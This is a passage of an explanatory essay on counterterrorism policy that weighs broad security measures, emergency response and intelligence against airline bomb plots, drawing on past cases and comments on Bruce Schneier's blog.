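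In the three-method model, a general measure that cuts every method's chance of success by a tenth leaves the attacker with a 45 per cent chance. That is no better than the result of the rule against A alone, even if every attacker responds to that rule by switching methods. A broad measure therefore also has to be strong. Officials may find it easier to believe in a broad measure because no single test can prove that it has failed.

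Emergency response also works against any kind of attack, and it can save many lives after a bombing in a station or shopping mall. It can do much less for people on an aircraft that breaks up at high altitude, so its benefits are a better argument for using it to protect the rest of the country than for relaxing airport checks.

Intelligence has the best record against bomb plots. Surveillance stopped the London group in 2006, a tip stopped the cargo bombs in 2010, and an informant stopped the new underwear bomb in 2012. None of these methods depended on what the bombs contained or where the attackers had hidden them. Schneier said the London investigation would have worked just as well if the targets had been cinemas.

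Intelligence failures are just as important. In 2009 American analysts failed to connect a warning from Abdulmutallab's father with other reports. In 2017 the Australian authorities learned of the Sydney plot only after the brothers had taken their bomb to the airport. Spending more on intelligence may not help if agencies struggle to make sense of what they already know. Nobody can count the plots that intelligence missed but the attackers abandoned for other reasons.

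Specific rules can make intelligence work easier, as two readers argued in the comments on Schneier's post about the London plot. One, signing as Jamie, wrote that a more complicated plot takes longer to plan, which gives the police longer to find it and the plotters longer to lose their nerve. The other, Spider, added that when plotters need more time, money or expertise, investigators get more chances to intercept a message or recruit a defector. The London plot fits this argument, because the police were watching while the group prepared its unusual explosive.
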